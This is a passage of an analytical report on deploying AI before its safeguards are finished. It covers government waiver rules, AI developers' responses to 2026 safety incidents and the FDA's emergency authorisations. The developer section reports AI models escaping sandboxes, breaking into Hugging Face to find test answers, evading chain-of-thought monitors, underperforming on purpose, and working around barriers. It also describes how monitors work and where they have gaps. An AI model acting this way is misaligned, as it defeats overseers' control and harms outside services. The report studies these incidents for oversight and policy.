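The memo sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose use can have significant consequences for people. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* lists testing before deployment, continued monitoring, human oversight and public accountability among these practices. Agencies had 365 days to document that they complied. According to the law firm Wiley's *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, an agency must safely stop using a system that does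 not comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer waives one or more of the requirements.

The waiver doesn't seem to require an emergency. Roughly, an agency can waive a requirement if meeting it would make people less safe overall or seriously obstruct the agency's critical work. In the hospital scenario, the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs its own hospitals, could argue either. If the repair model counted as high-impact, the department's chief AI officer could waive testing and let staff use it immediately. Engineers could then finish the tests while the hospitals relied on the model, so the waiver would officially permit concurrent design.

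Waiving one practice leaves the others in place, so the department would still have to monitor the model if it had waived only the testing. It would also have to track the waiver, report it to OMB and disclose it publicly. The waiver would not release the developer from its own framework, because the memo covers only what agencies must do. A developer that had promised to finish the classifier before supplying the model would still break that promise if it supplied the model early.

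The weakness is that the official who grants the waiver works for the agency that wants the system, and the waiver does not appear to have a fixed end date. Disclosure partly makes up for this, because Congress, journalists and affected people can at least find out that an agency has set a requirement aside and ask why.

### Weapons and urgent military need

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023) sets policy for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It is meant to reduce the chance and consequences of failures that could make a weapon attack an unintended target. In August 2026, the department, now called the Department of War, still included the January 2023 version in its official list, *DoW Issuances*.

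Certain weapons need a senior review on top of the normal one. Three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development begins, and a slightly different group of three must approve it before the military fields it. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive most of the senior review, but not the legal review, "in cases of urgent military need". The normal weapons process still applies, so the waiver doesn't allow the military to field an unexamined weapon.

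Human Rights Watch (2023) counts the waiver among the directive's significant loopholes. The objection is reasonable, since armed forces in a war could describe most of their needs as urgent. But taking months to review a defence against incoming missiles might lead to more deaths than the review prevented, and only one very senior person has the power to waive it.

There is little public evidence about how the military has used this power. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. Breaking Defense pointed out that either no proposed weapon had the features that trigger the review, or any that did had received a waiver. The statement is old and doesn't prove abuse, but outsiders can't tell which explanation is correct. A public record of waivers, like the one under M-25-21, would let them tell.

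### The EU's Code of Practice for frontier developers

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include large cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Developers that don't sign it must show compliance by other means, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). Signing doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance, as the European Union clarified in its 2026 regulation, but developers may rely on a code that the authorities have assessed as adequate.

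A developer that has signed the Code may develop, release or use a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must restrict the model or add safeguards before proceeding. The developer defines the risk levels and the safeguards for each, so the Code's effect on an unfinished classifier depends on those definitions.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how much this can matter. METR based the example mainly on the Code but does not present it as an official interpretation. One of its levels covers models that succeed half the time at hacking challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours. Before releasing such a model outside the company, the developer must check the identity of anyone who wants to use its advanced hacking abilities, monitor for criminal use, and make a "best-effort" attempt at refusal training and filtering.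 The rough classifier in the hospital scenario might well count as a best effort.

The same document is much stricter about biological and chemical weapons. The filters must block harmful answers robustly, and the developer must verify that red-teamers cannot find a single universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of testing. No engineer could finish that work during an emergency, and releasing the model with a rough filter would violate the framework.

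#### A late report is not a late safeguard

Under the Code, a signatory normally gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases a model. The report explains the risks, the safeguards and the reasons for going ahead. If the AI Office considers that the developer is acting in good faith, the developer may send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it promptly sends an interim report with its reasons for going ahead.

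Fifteen business days is about three weeks, almost exactly the time the engineers need in the hospital scenario. The developer can use that time to finish writing about the classifier. But it must have judged the risk acceptable before the release, so if that judgement depends on the classifier, the classifier must already be finished by then.

Designing the classifier during deployment would therefore breach the Code if the developer could not honestly call the risk acceptable with the rough version in place. The developer would then struggle to show that it had met the Act's duty to reduce the risk. A developer that hadn't signed the Code could more easily argue that it had complied with the Act, which does not require a particular classifier or set out the order of work in as much detail as the Code. If restricted access and human review of the logs made the risk acceptable without the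 finished classifier, a signatory could release the model without breaching the Code or the Act.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Zhang and colleagues explain that it requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the developer's tests and safeguards, but California does not decide which safeguards are good enough.

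A developer that violates its own framework can therefore break the law. Some frameworks forbid release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, as OpenAI's does for High models. If a developer with such a rule released the repair model while admitting that its safeguards fell short, it would be violating its framework, and California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. A developer whose framework permits temporary departures, as Anthropic's does, would probably comply if it released the same model with the same rough classifier.

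This gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, since firm promises create a legal risk that vague ones avoid. The incentive is limited, because $1 million is small for a company with billions in revenue. Developers may care more about the publicity or about what a court case would reveal.

SB 53 also lets developers change their frameworks during a crisis. A developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Read literally, this would let a developer relax its rule on the first day of the hospital attacks, release the model, finish the classifier on day 20 and publish the change on day 30. A regulator might not accept an unpublished change as a defence, and the law also forbids materially misleading statements about whether a developer is following its framework. Anthropic's policy would not allow the delay in publishing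 the change.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish and implement frameworks that outline their safeguards and "describe in detail" how they test for catastrophic risks. The bill that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further and forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so releasing the repair model could have been illegal whatever the developer's framework allowed. The final version seems to have replaced this ban with something much closer to California's approach, so concurrent design would usually be illegal only if it broke the developer's own framework.

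The same test would apply to Illinois SB 315 or any other state measure. If the measure only enforces the developer's framework, the framework's wording matters most. If it sets a separate standard for release, the developer must meet that standard as well. An executive order of December 2025 challenged state AI laws, but Zhang and colleagues note that overriding them generally takes an act of Congress.

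All these rules give the authorities a bigger role after something goes wrong. California requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The EU's Code allows two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If an attacker got past the rough classifier and used the model to shut down another hospital, the developer would have to report the incident quickly, even if the release had been lawful.

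### China plans for emergencies caused by AI

China's emergency planning addresses AI more explicitly than that of the EU or the American states, but it mainly covers emergencies that AI causes. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area that needs monitoring and prevention.

TC260, a national standards committee, followed with guidelines for generative AI services, finalized in September 2025. They use the four phases of China's emergency law: prevention and preparation, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery. They sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and cover AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models. Under the guidelines, providers should prepare for incidents, monitor their models' inputs and outputs, respond quickly and assess their response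 afterwards.

These guidelines fit a failure in a system already in use, not a new release. If the repair model's filters failed while hospitals depended on it, the response phase would call for fast action, which could include a provisional safeguard. Since August 2023, China has required providers of public-facing generative AI that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. None of the instruments that Zhang and colleagues describe lifts this requirement in a crisis. The rule covers services for the public, however, so it might not apply to a release restricted to named hospitals.

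China's current rules deal mostly with harmful content and ordinary security problems. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks and make developers adopt safety frameworks. They compare their proposal to fire-resistant building codes, which prevent fires, rather than to fire escapes. A voluntary framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025 already works similarly. When a model approaches a "yellow line", the developer adds protection and oversight before proceeding, and crossing a "red line" can lead to limits on development or release.

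### Who decides, for how long, and who checks

The four explicit exceptions differ most in who grants them and what happens afterwards.

| Exception | Who decides? | What can the user postpone or skip? | What still applies? | Is there a time limit? | What happens afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 46 | National market surveillance authority | The formal conformity assessment | The Act's safety requirements | Yes, a limited period | The Commission and other countries can object |
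| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Judge or independent authority | Approval before an urgent use | Minimum use, national safeguards and a rights assessment | Police must request approval within 24 hours | A refusal ends the use, and police delete the data |
| Memorandum M-25-21 | The agency's chief AI officer | One or more minimum safety practices | Every practice not waived | No fixed end date | The agency reports the waiver to OMB and discloses it |
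| Directive 3000.09 | Deputy Secretary of Defense | Most of the senior review | Legal review and the normal weapons process | No fixed end date | No clear duty to tell the public |

EU rules let an outside authority decide, but they postpone only proof or permission. The American waivers can remove more of the protection, but the decision is made inside the organisation that wants the system. M-25-21 comes closest to allowing safeguards to be designed during deployment, because it lets an agency use a system before anyone has tested it. Emergency authorisation of medical products is an even closer parallel, because a regulator outside the company can allow a product to be used on incomplete evidence.

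SB 53 and the RAISE Act provide no equivalent authority that a frontier developer in the hospital scenario could ask. The developer's executives would decide whether the release was consistent with its framework, and a regulator could challenge their decision later. In the EU, a signatory to the Code would at least send the AI Office an interim report, but the developer would still make the initial judgement that the risk is acceptable.

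## What have developers done when safeguards were not ready?

OpenAI's executives had to make this kind of judgement several times in 2026. From July to October, the company twice stopped training its strongest models, and between those two stoppages it released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical. Outsiders can use its blog posts from those months to reconstruct much of what it stopped, what it allowed to continue and when. But nearly all the evidence comes from OpenAI, which wanted to release the model.

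### The Hugging Face incident

In July OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a test in which models try to turn software flaws into working attacks. To measure the models' full ability, the company switched off the classifiers it uses in its products and made the models less likely to refuse. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that the company never intended to release.

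With those protections off, safety depended on isolating the models from the internet. They could install software through an internal server, and they found a previously unknown flaw in it that let them get online. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 21 July and later added that the models had entered a small number of accounts on other services. Hugging Face's team had already detected and stopped the intrusion into its systems.

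OpenAI was not running its misbehaviour monitors on this test. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Until then, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, mainly its employees' use of frontier models and its largest training runs.

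OpenAI already had a form of monitoring but had decided that this test didn't need it. The repair was quicker because engineers could extend and improve the existing system. A rule against releasing models with unfinished safeguards would not have prevented the incident, because the test was not a release and nobody had listed the monitors as a requirement for it.

### Emergency restrictions and a two-week pause

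OpenAI first stopped the dangerous activity. It paused the riskiest research runs, shut down the prototype, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access to it. It also imposed strict controls on its infrastructure while engineers patched the flaws, and accepted that research would slow down.

OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks, often using tools such as a computer terminal, and earns rewards for doing them well. During the pause, engineers strengthened the research systems, attacked them to find weaknesses, and extended the monitoring. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August without giving exact dates.

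eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* pointed out that the pause was narrower than the word implies. Other research continued in the meantime. Still, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development because of safety concerns.

OpenAI let some of the paused projects resume before it had finished defining its stronger isolation rules, so some researchers were using frontier models again while colleagues were still designing those rules.

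This is concurrent design, but it took place inside the company and with less access than before the incident. OpenAI tightened the controls on every project that resumed and kept the others paused until engineers could move them to a more secure environment, starting with safety and alignment research. A hospital release would instead give a dangerous model to people who did not have it before.

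The first restrictions came immediately after the break-in, and OpenAI named the incident as one of two reasons for the wider changes. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", which is true of some of them because Astra's abilities had raised the standard at about the same time.

### Astra between 7 August and 3 September

The other reason emerged on the night of 6 August, when OpenAI staff concluded from several days of test results and expert assessments that they could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. The company published the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of Astra with tools. According to Axios, it also told the White House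 that it planned to delay the release.

OpenAI applied restrictions when it suspected that Astra had reached Critical, while it was still gathering evidence. Acting early was important because the Preparedness Framework requires strong safeguards during development once a model reaches Critical, and OpenAI did not formally say that Astra had done so until 1 September. A company that wanted to delay its obligations could have spent the preceding 25 days gathering more evidence while training the model as usual.

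Three things happened to Astra and its successors in August:

- **OpenAI delayed some work.** It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which was meant for future versions of Astra, until 28 August. In mid-August a significant number of other Astra projects were also on hold. A few smaller experimental runs were still waiting on 1 September.
- **Some work continued.** OpenAI allowed training and tests that met the new requirements, and used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and the safeguards before restarting the largest one.
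- **It finished other work before the release.** According to OpenAI, this included stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, monitoring of its whole course of action during a task, and an alignment test that a model must pass before employees can use it.

For the public release, OpenAI said it had protections in place against both deliberate misuse and the model acting without permission. The misuse protections were refusal training, classifiers and the investigation of suspicious accounts. To keep the model from acting without permission, OpenAI relied on alignment training and monitors that can stop a task. On 1 September, it said these protections were sufficient under its framework.

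Some of the testing finished very close to the launch. On 1 September OpenAI was still running a new wave of red-teaming, and two days later it reported that it had completed new rounds of automated attacks and used them to confirm its improvements. The company may well have been ready to postpone the launch if these attacks had succeeded, but outsiders cannot know how bad the results would have had to be for it to do so.

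OpenAI also released Astra with a known weakness in one layer of protection. The company's monitors rely partly on reading Astra's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces as it works. Astra was better than Sol at controlling this reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught, and it sometimes got past the internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

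A sceptic could call this concurrent design, since OpenAI started selling Astra while it was still investigating how far it could trust the monitors. OpenAI answers that the evasion occurred mostly when testers asked for it, that Astra otherwise respected restrictions better than Sol, and that monitoring is only a second line of defence. That seems reasonable for September, when OpenAI had other safeguards to rely on, but it would be much less convincing if a future model's release depended mainly on the monitors.

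### How strong is the evidence for the new safeguards?

Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak test, compared with 59% for Sol, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, or to about a fifth. OpenAI created the test, ran it and reported the result. Its announcement does not give the number of requests, their difficulty or how staff chose them. A set built largely from old jailbreaks would be easier for a model trained to resist them.

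An average is also a poor measure of protection against a determined attacker. If each try had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of twenty tries would succeed about 83% of the time. Real tries are not independent, and repeated attempts may draw attention to the account. OpenAI makes Astra refuse more for accounts it considers risky, and its classifiers can block answers the model would give. The 91.5% seems to cover only the model's own refusals, so the complete system may do better.

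The percentage also doesn't count legitimate requests, so a model that refused everything would score 100% while being useless to the hospitals. OpenAI expected interruptions at launch, which could affect even long tasks with little connection to cybersecurity.

#### A trap modelled on the July break-in

OpenAI also built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks. The test gave the models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, while Astra never tried it.

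Astra's perfect score is encouraging because the test targeted the behaviour that caused the July incident, and OpenAI ran it with the safeguards only observing, so they could not hide a bad tendency. But Astra may have known it was being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on the documentation for later OpenAI models, describes the original Astra as already highly aware of when it was being tested, including in ways it didn't mention. If so, the score partly reflects how Astra behaves when it suspects a test. Astra would still be responding better than Sol did, but the real rate of the behaviour may not be zero.

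#### What the monitors cost

The monitoring system starts with activation classifiers, small detectors that check a model's internal activity for worrying patterns each time it produces a piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to AI reviewers, which use more computing. The reviewers examine the model's reasoning and actions and can alert a person. In August OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, though this varied widely between projects.

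Constantin described this as "a fifth of the machine, spent watching the machine". That slightly overstates it, because the 20% applies only to the computing that OpenAI monitors. The figure is an internal estimate of how much computing the safeguard uses, and it doesn't measure whether the safeguard works. A developer in a crisis would still need to know it, because if the hospitals needed a monitor like this for thousands of long tasks, somebody would have to find the extra computers on the first day.

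OpenAI was still evaluating part of the system when it published a fuller description in late October. It did not yet know how well the first detectors would catch unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. It therefore sent the next reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the detectors had passed as harmless, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*, a Spanish-language news report. This is a sensible way to run a provisional safeguard because the sample can reveal what the detectors miss, although a rare problem could still fall in the other 95%.

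#### Replaying July with the new monitors

OpenAI then tested the expanded system on the incident that had prompted much of the work. It ran the monitors on the recorded activity of the July models, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the models first escaped from their isolated environment. In the real incident, the models did not breach Hugging Face until more than 30 hours after that point. OpenAI concluded that its staff would have had time to stop them.

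The gap is so large that even a slow response would probably have been enough. But when the engineers improved the monitors, they already knew what had happened in July, so the replay is a weaker test than an unfamiliar incident would be. A live model might also change its behaviour if it noticed the monitors, which the recorded models could not do. And an alert would have helped only if somebody had believed it and acted on it. Diario TI noted that nobody had published an independent validation of the replay.

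OpenAI had said on 1 September that its July production safeguards would have prevented that month's incident if it had been using them. This claim also rests on the company's own retrospective test. If the claim is right, the main failure in July was a decision about where to use safeguards, and OpenAI could have corrected it without designing new ones.

### The September bypass and the second pause

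On about 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access from an environment that was supposed to have none. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. OpenAI contained the incident and then paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models.

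This incident is better evidence for the monitors than the replay, because nobody arranged it and the alert came during the training run. But it is only one success, and OpenAI supplied the times. The monitors may also have missed other escapes without the company knowing.

In August, OpenAI said it had added controls to keep risky work off the internet, and it restarted its largest run on 28 August because the new requirements were in place. About three weeks later, a model found a way out, which is evidence that the isolation was not effective. "In place" meant only that engineers had built the controls, which did not guarantee that they would hold against the strongest models.

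The second pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI used teams of AI agents to attack its research environment. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped from their isolated environments, moved between systems, reached the internet and communicated with agents they were supposed to be separated from. Engineers patched the flaws, tightened network security and improved the systems for shutting models down. Training and internal use resumed on 1 October.

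OpenAI said it had not found a route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out difficult routes, which a very capable model might find. By November the company had decided that frontier training should, for now, have no live internet access, and it said it kept testing the barriers.

In October, two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reported several new weaknesses in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

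This finding matters for the July replay, because a monitor can only raise an alert about activity it receives. It also shows why the developer's own tests are not enough, since outsiders found a serious hole in the system even after OpenAI's engineers had tried hard to break it.

In September, OpenAI responded mainly by delaying. It stopped training its strongest models while it repaired the isolation, and later held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. With GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI instead adjusted how the model refuses high-risk requests after tests showed that it had become easier to jailbreak. thezvi judged that this only partly mitigated the problem. If OpenAI was right to consider the adjusted version safe enough, the change was an ordinary repair before release.

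### Anthropic's protections for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, a year before OpenAI acted on a suspicion of this kind, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter ASL-3 protections as a precaution. It had not established that the model needed them, but it could no longer clearly rule out, from its tests, that Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic continued to study whether the model had crossed the threshold for requiring those protections.

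The classifiers against weapons requests were already running when customers got Opus 4. Anthropic called this step "provisional" because its judgement that the model required them was provisional, and it could have removed them if later tests had shown that the model didn't. The hospital case is almost the reverse, because there the developer knows that the model needs a classifier but does not have one.

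The security half of ASL-3 is harder to classify, because Anthropic had narrowed it eight days before the release. After that change, any remaining work on stopping sophisticated insiders was no longer required. Formally, Anthropic met all of its policy's requirements before releasing the model. Someone who thinks the old standard was right could say that Anthropic released the model with a safeguard missing. Even on that view, the amendment was not an emergency exception, because Anthropic did not cite an outside crisis.

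### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

In 2026 Anthropic faced a problem closer to the hospital scenario, because its Claude Mythos Preview was very good at finding software flaws and could help both defenders and attackers. The company gave it only to selected organisations that maintain or protect important software. Anthropic said it would need better safeguards before offering such models widely, and that it planned to test those safeguards first on a less dangerous model.

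Limiting a dangerous model to defenders while testing filters on a weaker one is a useful alternative to concurrent design. The defenders get help early, and the engineers learn from customers' use of the weaker model, where a failed filter does less damage. The main safeguard for the dangerous model is limited access, which the developer can decide on before the release. The filters Anthropic still had to develop were for a wider release it had not yet made.

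The method has drawbacks. Selected organisations can misuse a model or lose control of their accounts, and a hospital outside the group gets no direct help. A filter that works on a weaker model may fail on a stronger one. But in the hospital scenario, a developer that had arranged something similar a year earlier would probably need to improvise much less.

Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and returned it to customers in July. The dates alone don't show that Anthropic was designing a safeguard. If it completed a necessary repair before returning the model, this was a delay. If it returned the model with a required safeguard still incomplete, it was designing the safeguard during deployment. If the withdrawal had nothing to do with a missing safeguard, the case is an example of neither.

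Withdrawing a model can hurt customers more than postponing its launch, as when hospitals have relied on a repair model for a year. A developer that can bring back an older model, or keep a few essential users connected under close supervision, has better choices than shutting down immediately or rushing out a patch for everyone.

### OpenAI's access tiers and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI uses restricted release more systematically than Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Its Daybreak programme includes Daybreak Blue, for vetted defenders, and Daybreak Red, which gives some customers advanced or unreleased models for simulated attacks. When OpenAI released Astra in September, it let only a small group of testers use the model's most advanced cyber abilities, and planned to extend access to Blue customers later.

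The difference between the tiers is large. In a test of attacks on software over a network, Astra refused every task even with Blue access. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released to selected Red customers on 5 November, completed 95%, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). Both models are rated Critical, so the same framework can allow nearly complete refusal for one group and extensive help for another if OpenAI judges the other protections good enough.

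The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards include stricter identity and account checks, more frequent check-ins with OpenAI during high-risk work, and extra monitoring. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* adds that high-risk tools work only from approved internet addresses. A stolen password alone would not be enough to use them, though a criminal inside an approved network might still succeed.

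OpenAI also trained the model to stay within the boundaries that a security tester sets. In tests without special instructions, it avoided services outside those boundaries 99.93% of the time, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. This is again OpenAI's own result, and it covers only customers who want the model to stay within limits, not those who deliberately set illegal ones.

OpenAI said it further refined its safeguards after an outside test. Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, tried OpenAI's permissive cyber models in a mock power plant, where GPT-6 Cyber found two previously unknown flaws in software used to manage the equipment that protects electrical circuits. The case suggests that developers can use realistic trials to learn some lessons that seem to require deployment, and a controlled laboratory is a much better place to learn them than a working power plant.

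Security researchers complained that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed, according to TechCrunch reporting relayed by The Vanguard USA. They have a point, especially if vetting takes weeks and an attack takes hours. But OpenAI can approve hospitals before they are attacked, and the complaint supports faster vetting and better-designed tiers at least as much as it supports releasing models with unfinished safeguards.

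### Has a developer said that it designed a safeguard during an urgent rollout?

In announcements about these cases, no company said it was still designing a required safeguard during an urgent public rollout. The METR and Redwood findings, as reported in October, don't include such a case either. OpenAI came closest in August, when it described research projects that had resumed while it was still defining stronger security rules. It spoke openly of urgency, but the research was internal, and OpenAI had stopped much of it.

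The next closest case is OpenAI's experience with its model for long tasks. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a barrier. OpenAI found that the new one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways around the barrier, as it did during a public contest to train a small language model efficiently. But OpenAI suspended access before it built the new monitor, so it did most of the design during a pause.

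The lack of an explicit admission is weak evidence that safeguards are always ready at release. An admission would mean that OpenAI had breached its own framework, so the company has a reason to describe safeguard work done after release as calibration or improvement. Sometimes that description will be correct. To tell whether it is, an outsider would need to know what the developer believed on the day of release, as well as what it published afterwards.

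### Which cases were really concurrent design?

The table sorts the cases by what was unfinished and who could use the model in the meantime.

| Case | What was unfinished? | Who had access meanwhile? | What was it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research projects, July and August 2026 | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | OpenAI's researchers, for the projects that resumed | Concurrent design for those projects; delay for the rest |
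| OpenAI's largest training run, until 28 August | Requirements for its training environment | Nobody, because the run was on hold | Delay |
| GPT-6 Astra's general release | Nothing that OpenAI considered required | The public, from September | Release after a delay |
| Astra's advanced cyber abilities | Preparation for wider access | A small group of testers | Restricted release |
| OpenAI's September pause | Repairs to the isolation | Nobody, for the paused work | Delay |
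| Claude Opus 4 | Possibly protection against insiders, which was no longer required | Customers | Normal release after a policy change |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Safeguards for general use | Selected defenders | Restricted release |
| Claude Fable 5 | The dates do not settle this | Customers, before and after the withdrawal | Withdrawal and return |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Preparation for wider access | Selected Daybreak Red customers | Restricted release |

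Only the first row is clearly a case of designing safeguards during deployment. In that case, the users were employees on machines that OpenAI controlled, so the rush did not give anyone outside the company a more dangerous model. OpenAI had also reduced what the models could do before it let the work continue.

The classification of Astra's general release is the most debatable. OpenAI knew that Astra could sometimes evade the monitors, so anyone who thinks reliable monitoring was essential for a Critical model could reasonably put the release in the same category as the research projects. The classification depends on whether refusal training, classifiers and the model's better behaviour were enough without reliable monitoring. OpenAI decided that they were, and in that respect it followed the normal order of work, though very quickly.

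None of these developers responded to an outside emergency by releasing a model to the public before its safeguards were ready. OpenAI and Anthropic did argue that defenders needed powerful models soon, but they limited who could use them. The cases are therefore good evidence that companies can pause and can help defenders through restricted access. They are much weaker evidence about what would happen if a company gave hospitals a model whose classifier still needed 20 days of work.

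## What happened when medicine relaxed its approval rules in a crisis?

Medicine has much more experience than the AI industry with letting people use products before the usual evidence is in. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must normally approve or clear new medicines and many medical devices before companies can sell them, but during the COVID-19 pandemic it allowed vaccines, tests, masks and ventilators onto the market under emergency rules. The FDA published a demanding standard for vaccines in advance, and the vaccines worked very well. It initially required almost nothing of antibody tests, many of which performed poorly.

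### How Emergency Use Authorization works

Emergency Use Authorization (EUA) lets the FDA permit an unapproved medical product, or a new use of an approved one, in an emergency. The FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017) describes the steps.

Before the FDA can authorise a product for emergency use, the Secretary of Health and Human Services must declare that circumstances justify such use, based on a formal finding of an actual or potential emergency or a serious threat. The declaration doesn't itself authorise any product. The secretary made one for COVID-19 tests on 4 February 2020.

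The FDA then checks four things. The disease must be serious or life-threatening. The available evidence must make it reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective", a lower standard than the proof of effectiveness needed for normal approval. The known and potential benefits must outweigh the known and potential risks. There must also be no adequate, approved and available alternative, although an approved product counts as unavailable if there isn't enough of it. A rule like this would exclude the repair model if the hospitals in the earlier scenario could get a tool with finished safeguards that did the same job.

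An authorisation comes with conditions. As far as the emergency allows, patients must be told what is known and unknown about the product and that they may refuse it. Makers of unapproved products must keep records, and the FDA requires monitoring and reporting of side effects. It can also limit who distributes the product, who receives it and how the company advertises it. The FDA publishes its reasons for each authorisation.

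The authorisation ends when the secretary's declaration does, unless the FDA revokes it earlier because the product has failed, new risks have appeared or the original criteria no longer hold. If it lasts more than a year, the FDA must tell the maker in writing what is preventing full approval. Patients who have started a treatment can continue it after a revocation if their doctor thinks it necessary.

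The FDA says it can act within hours or days if it has already seen the data, and it encourages companies to submit data before an emergency begins.

Emergency use authorization (EUA) lowers the amount of evidence a product needs, but the product, such as a vaccine, is normally finished when its maker applies. In the hospital scenario, the classifier is unfinished, and engineers would be changing it while people relied on it. A company must normally ask the FDA before changing an authorised test, according to *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), a review by the HHS Office of Inspector General, the health department's internal watchdog.

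### Vaccines: the standard came before the results

In June 2020, before the large American vaccine trials had started, the FDA said a COVID-19 vaccine should be at least 50% effective compared with a placebo. To guard against a lucky result, the lower end of the margin of error also had to be above 30%.

The FDA added its emergency requirements on 6 October in *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020). Companies had to follow at least half of their trial participants for two months or more after the last dose, which would catch most vaccine side effects because they usually appear within about six weeks. The FDA also wanted well over 3,000 vaccinated people followed for serious side effects, according to TechTarget's *FDA Issues Guidance for Emergency Use of COVID-19 Vaccines*, and at least five severe cases of COVID-19 in the placebo group, according to GBH's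 *FDA Releases Long-Awaited COVID-19 Vaccine Guidance* (2020). Without some severe cases among unvaccinated participants, nobody could tell whether the vaccine prevented them.

These requirements made it unlikely that a vaccine could be ready before the presidential election on 3 November. RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020) recounts earlier news reports that the White House was blocking the guidance, though two administration officials told GBH that it had simply gone through review. The legal scholars Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2021) describe repeated political pressure on the FDA and other health agencies throughout 2020.

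Publishing the standard early made it harder to relax. The guidance was not legally binding, so the FDA could have accepted a vaccine with three weeks of follow-up, but everyone would have seen it lower its own standard. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA centre responsible for vaccines, said in an FDA statement (2020) that openness about the criteria was critical to public confidence. Krause and Gruber (2020) similarly argued in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* that confidence would depend on how rigorous the criteria were, including the length of follow-up.

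Pfizer and BioNTech announced their first results on 9 November, applied on 20 November once they had the two months of safety data, and received authorisation on 11 December. Their vaccine was about 95% effective. Moderna's, which was about 94% effective, was authorised a week later.

During the wait, COVID-19 was killing more than a thousand Americans a day. Starting vaccinations eleven days earlier would have prevented some of those deaths, but only a small share, because the first doses were scarce. The first two vaccines also passed the FDA's standard easily, so we don't know what the agency would have done with one that was 48% effective in the middle of a deadly winter.

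### Antibody tests: the FDA let companies go first

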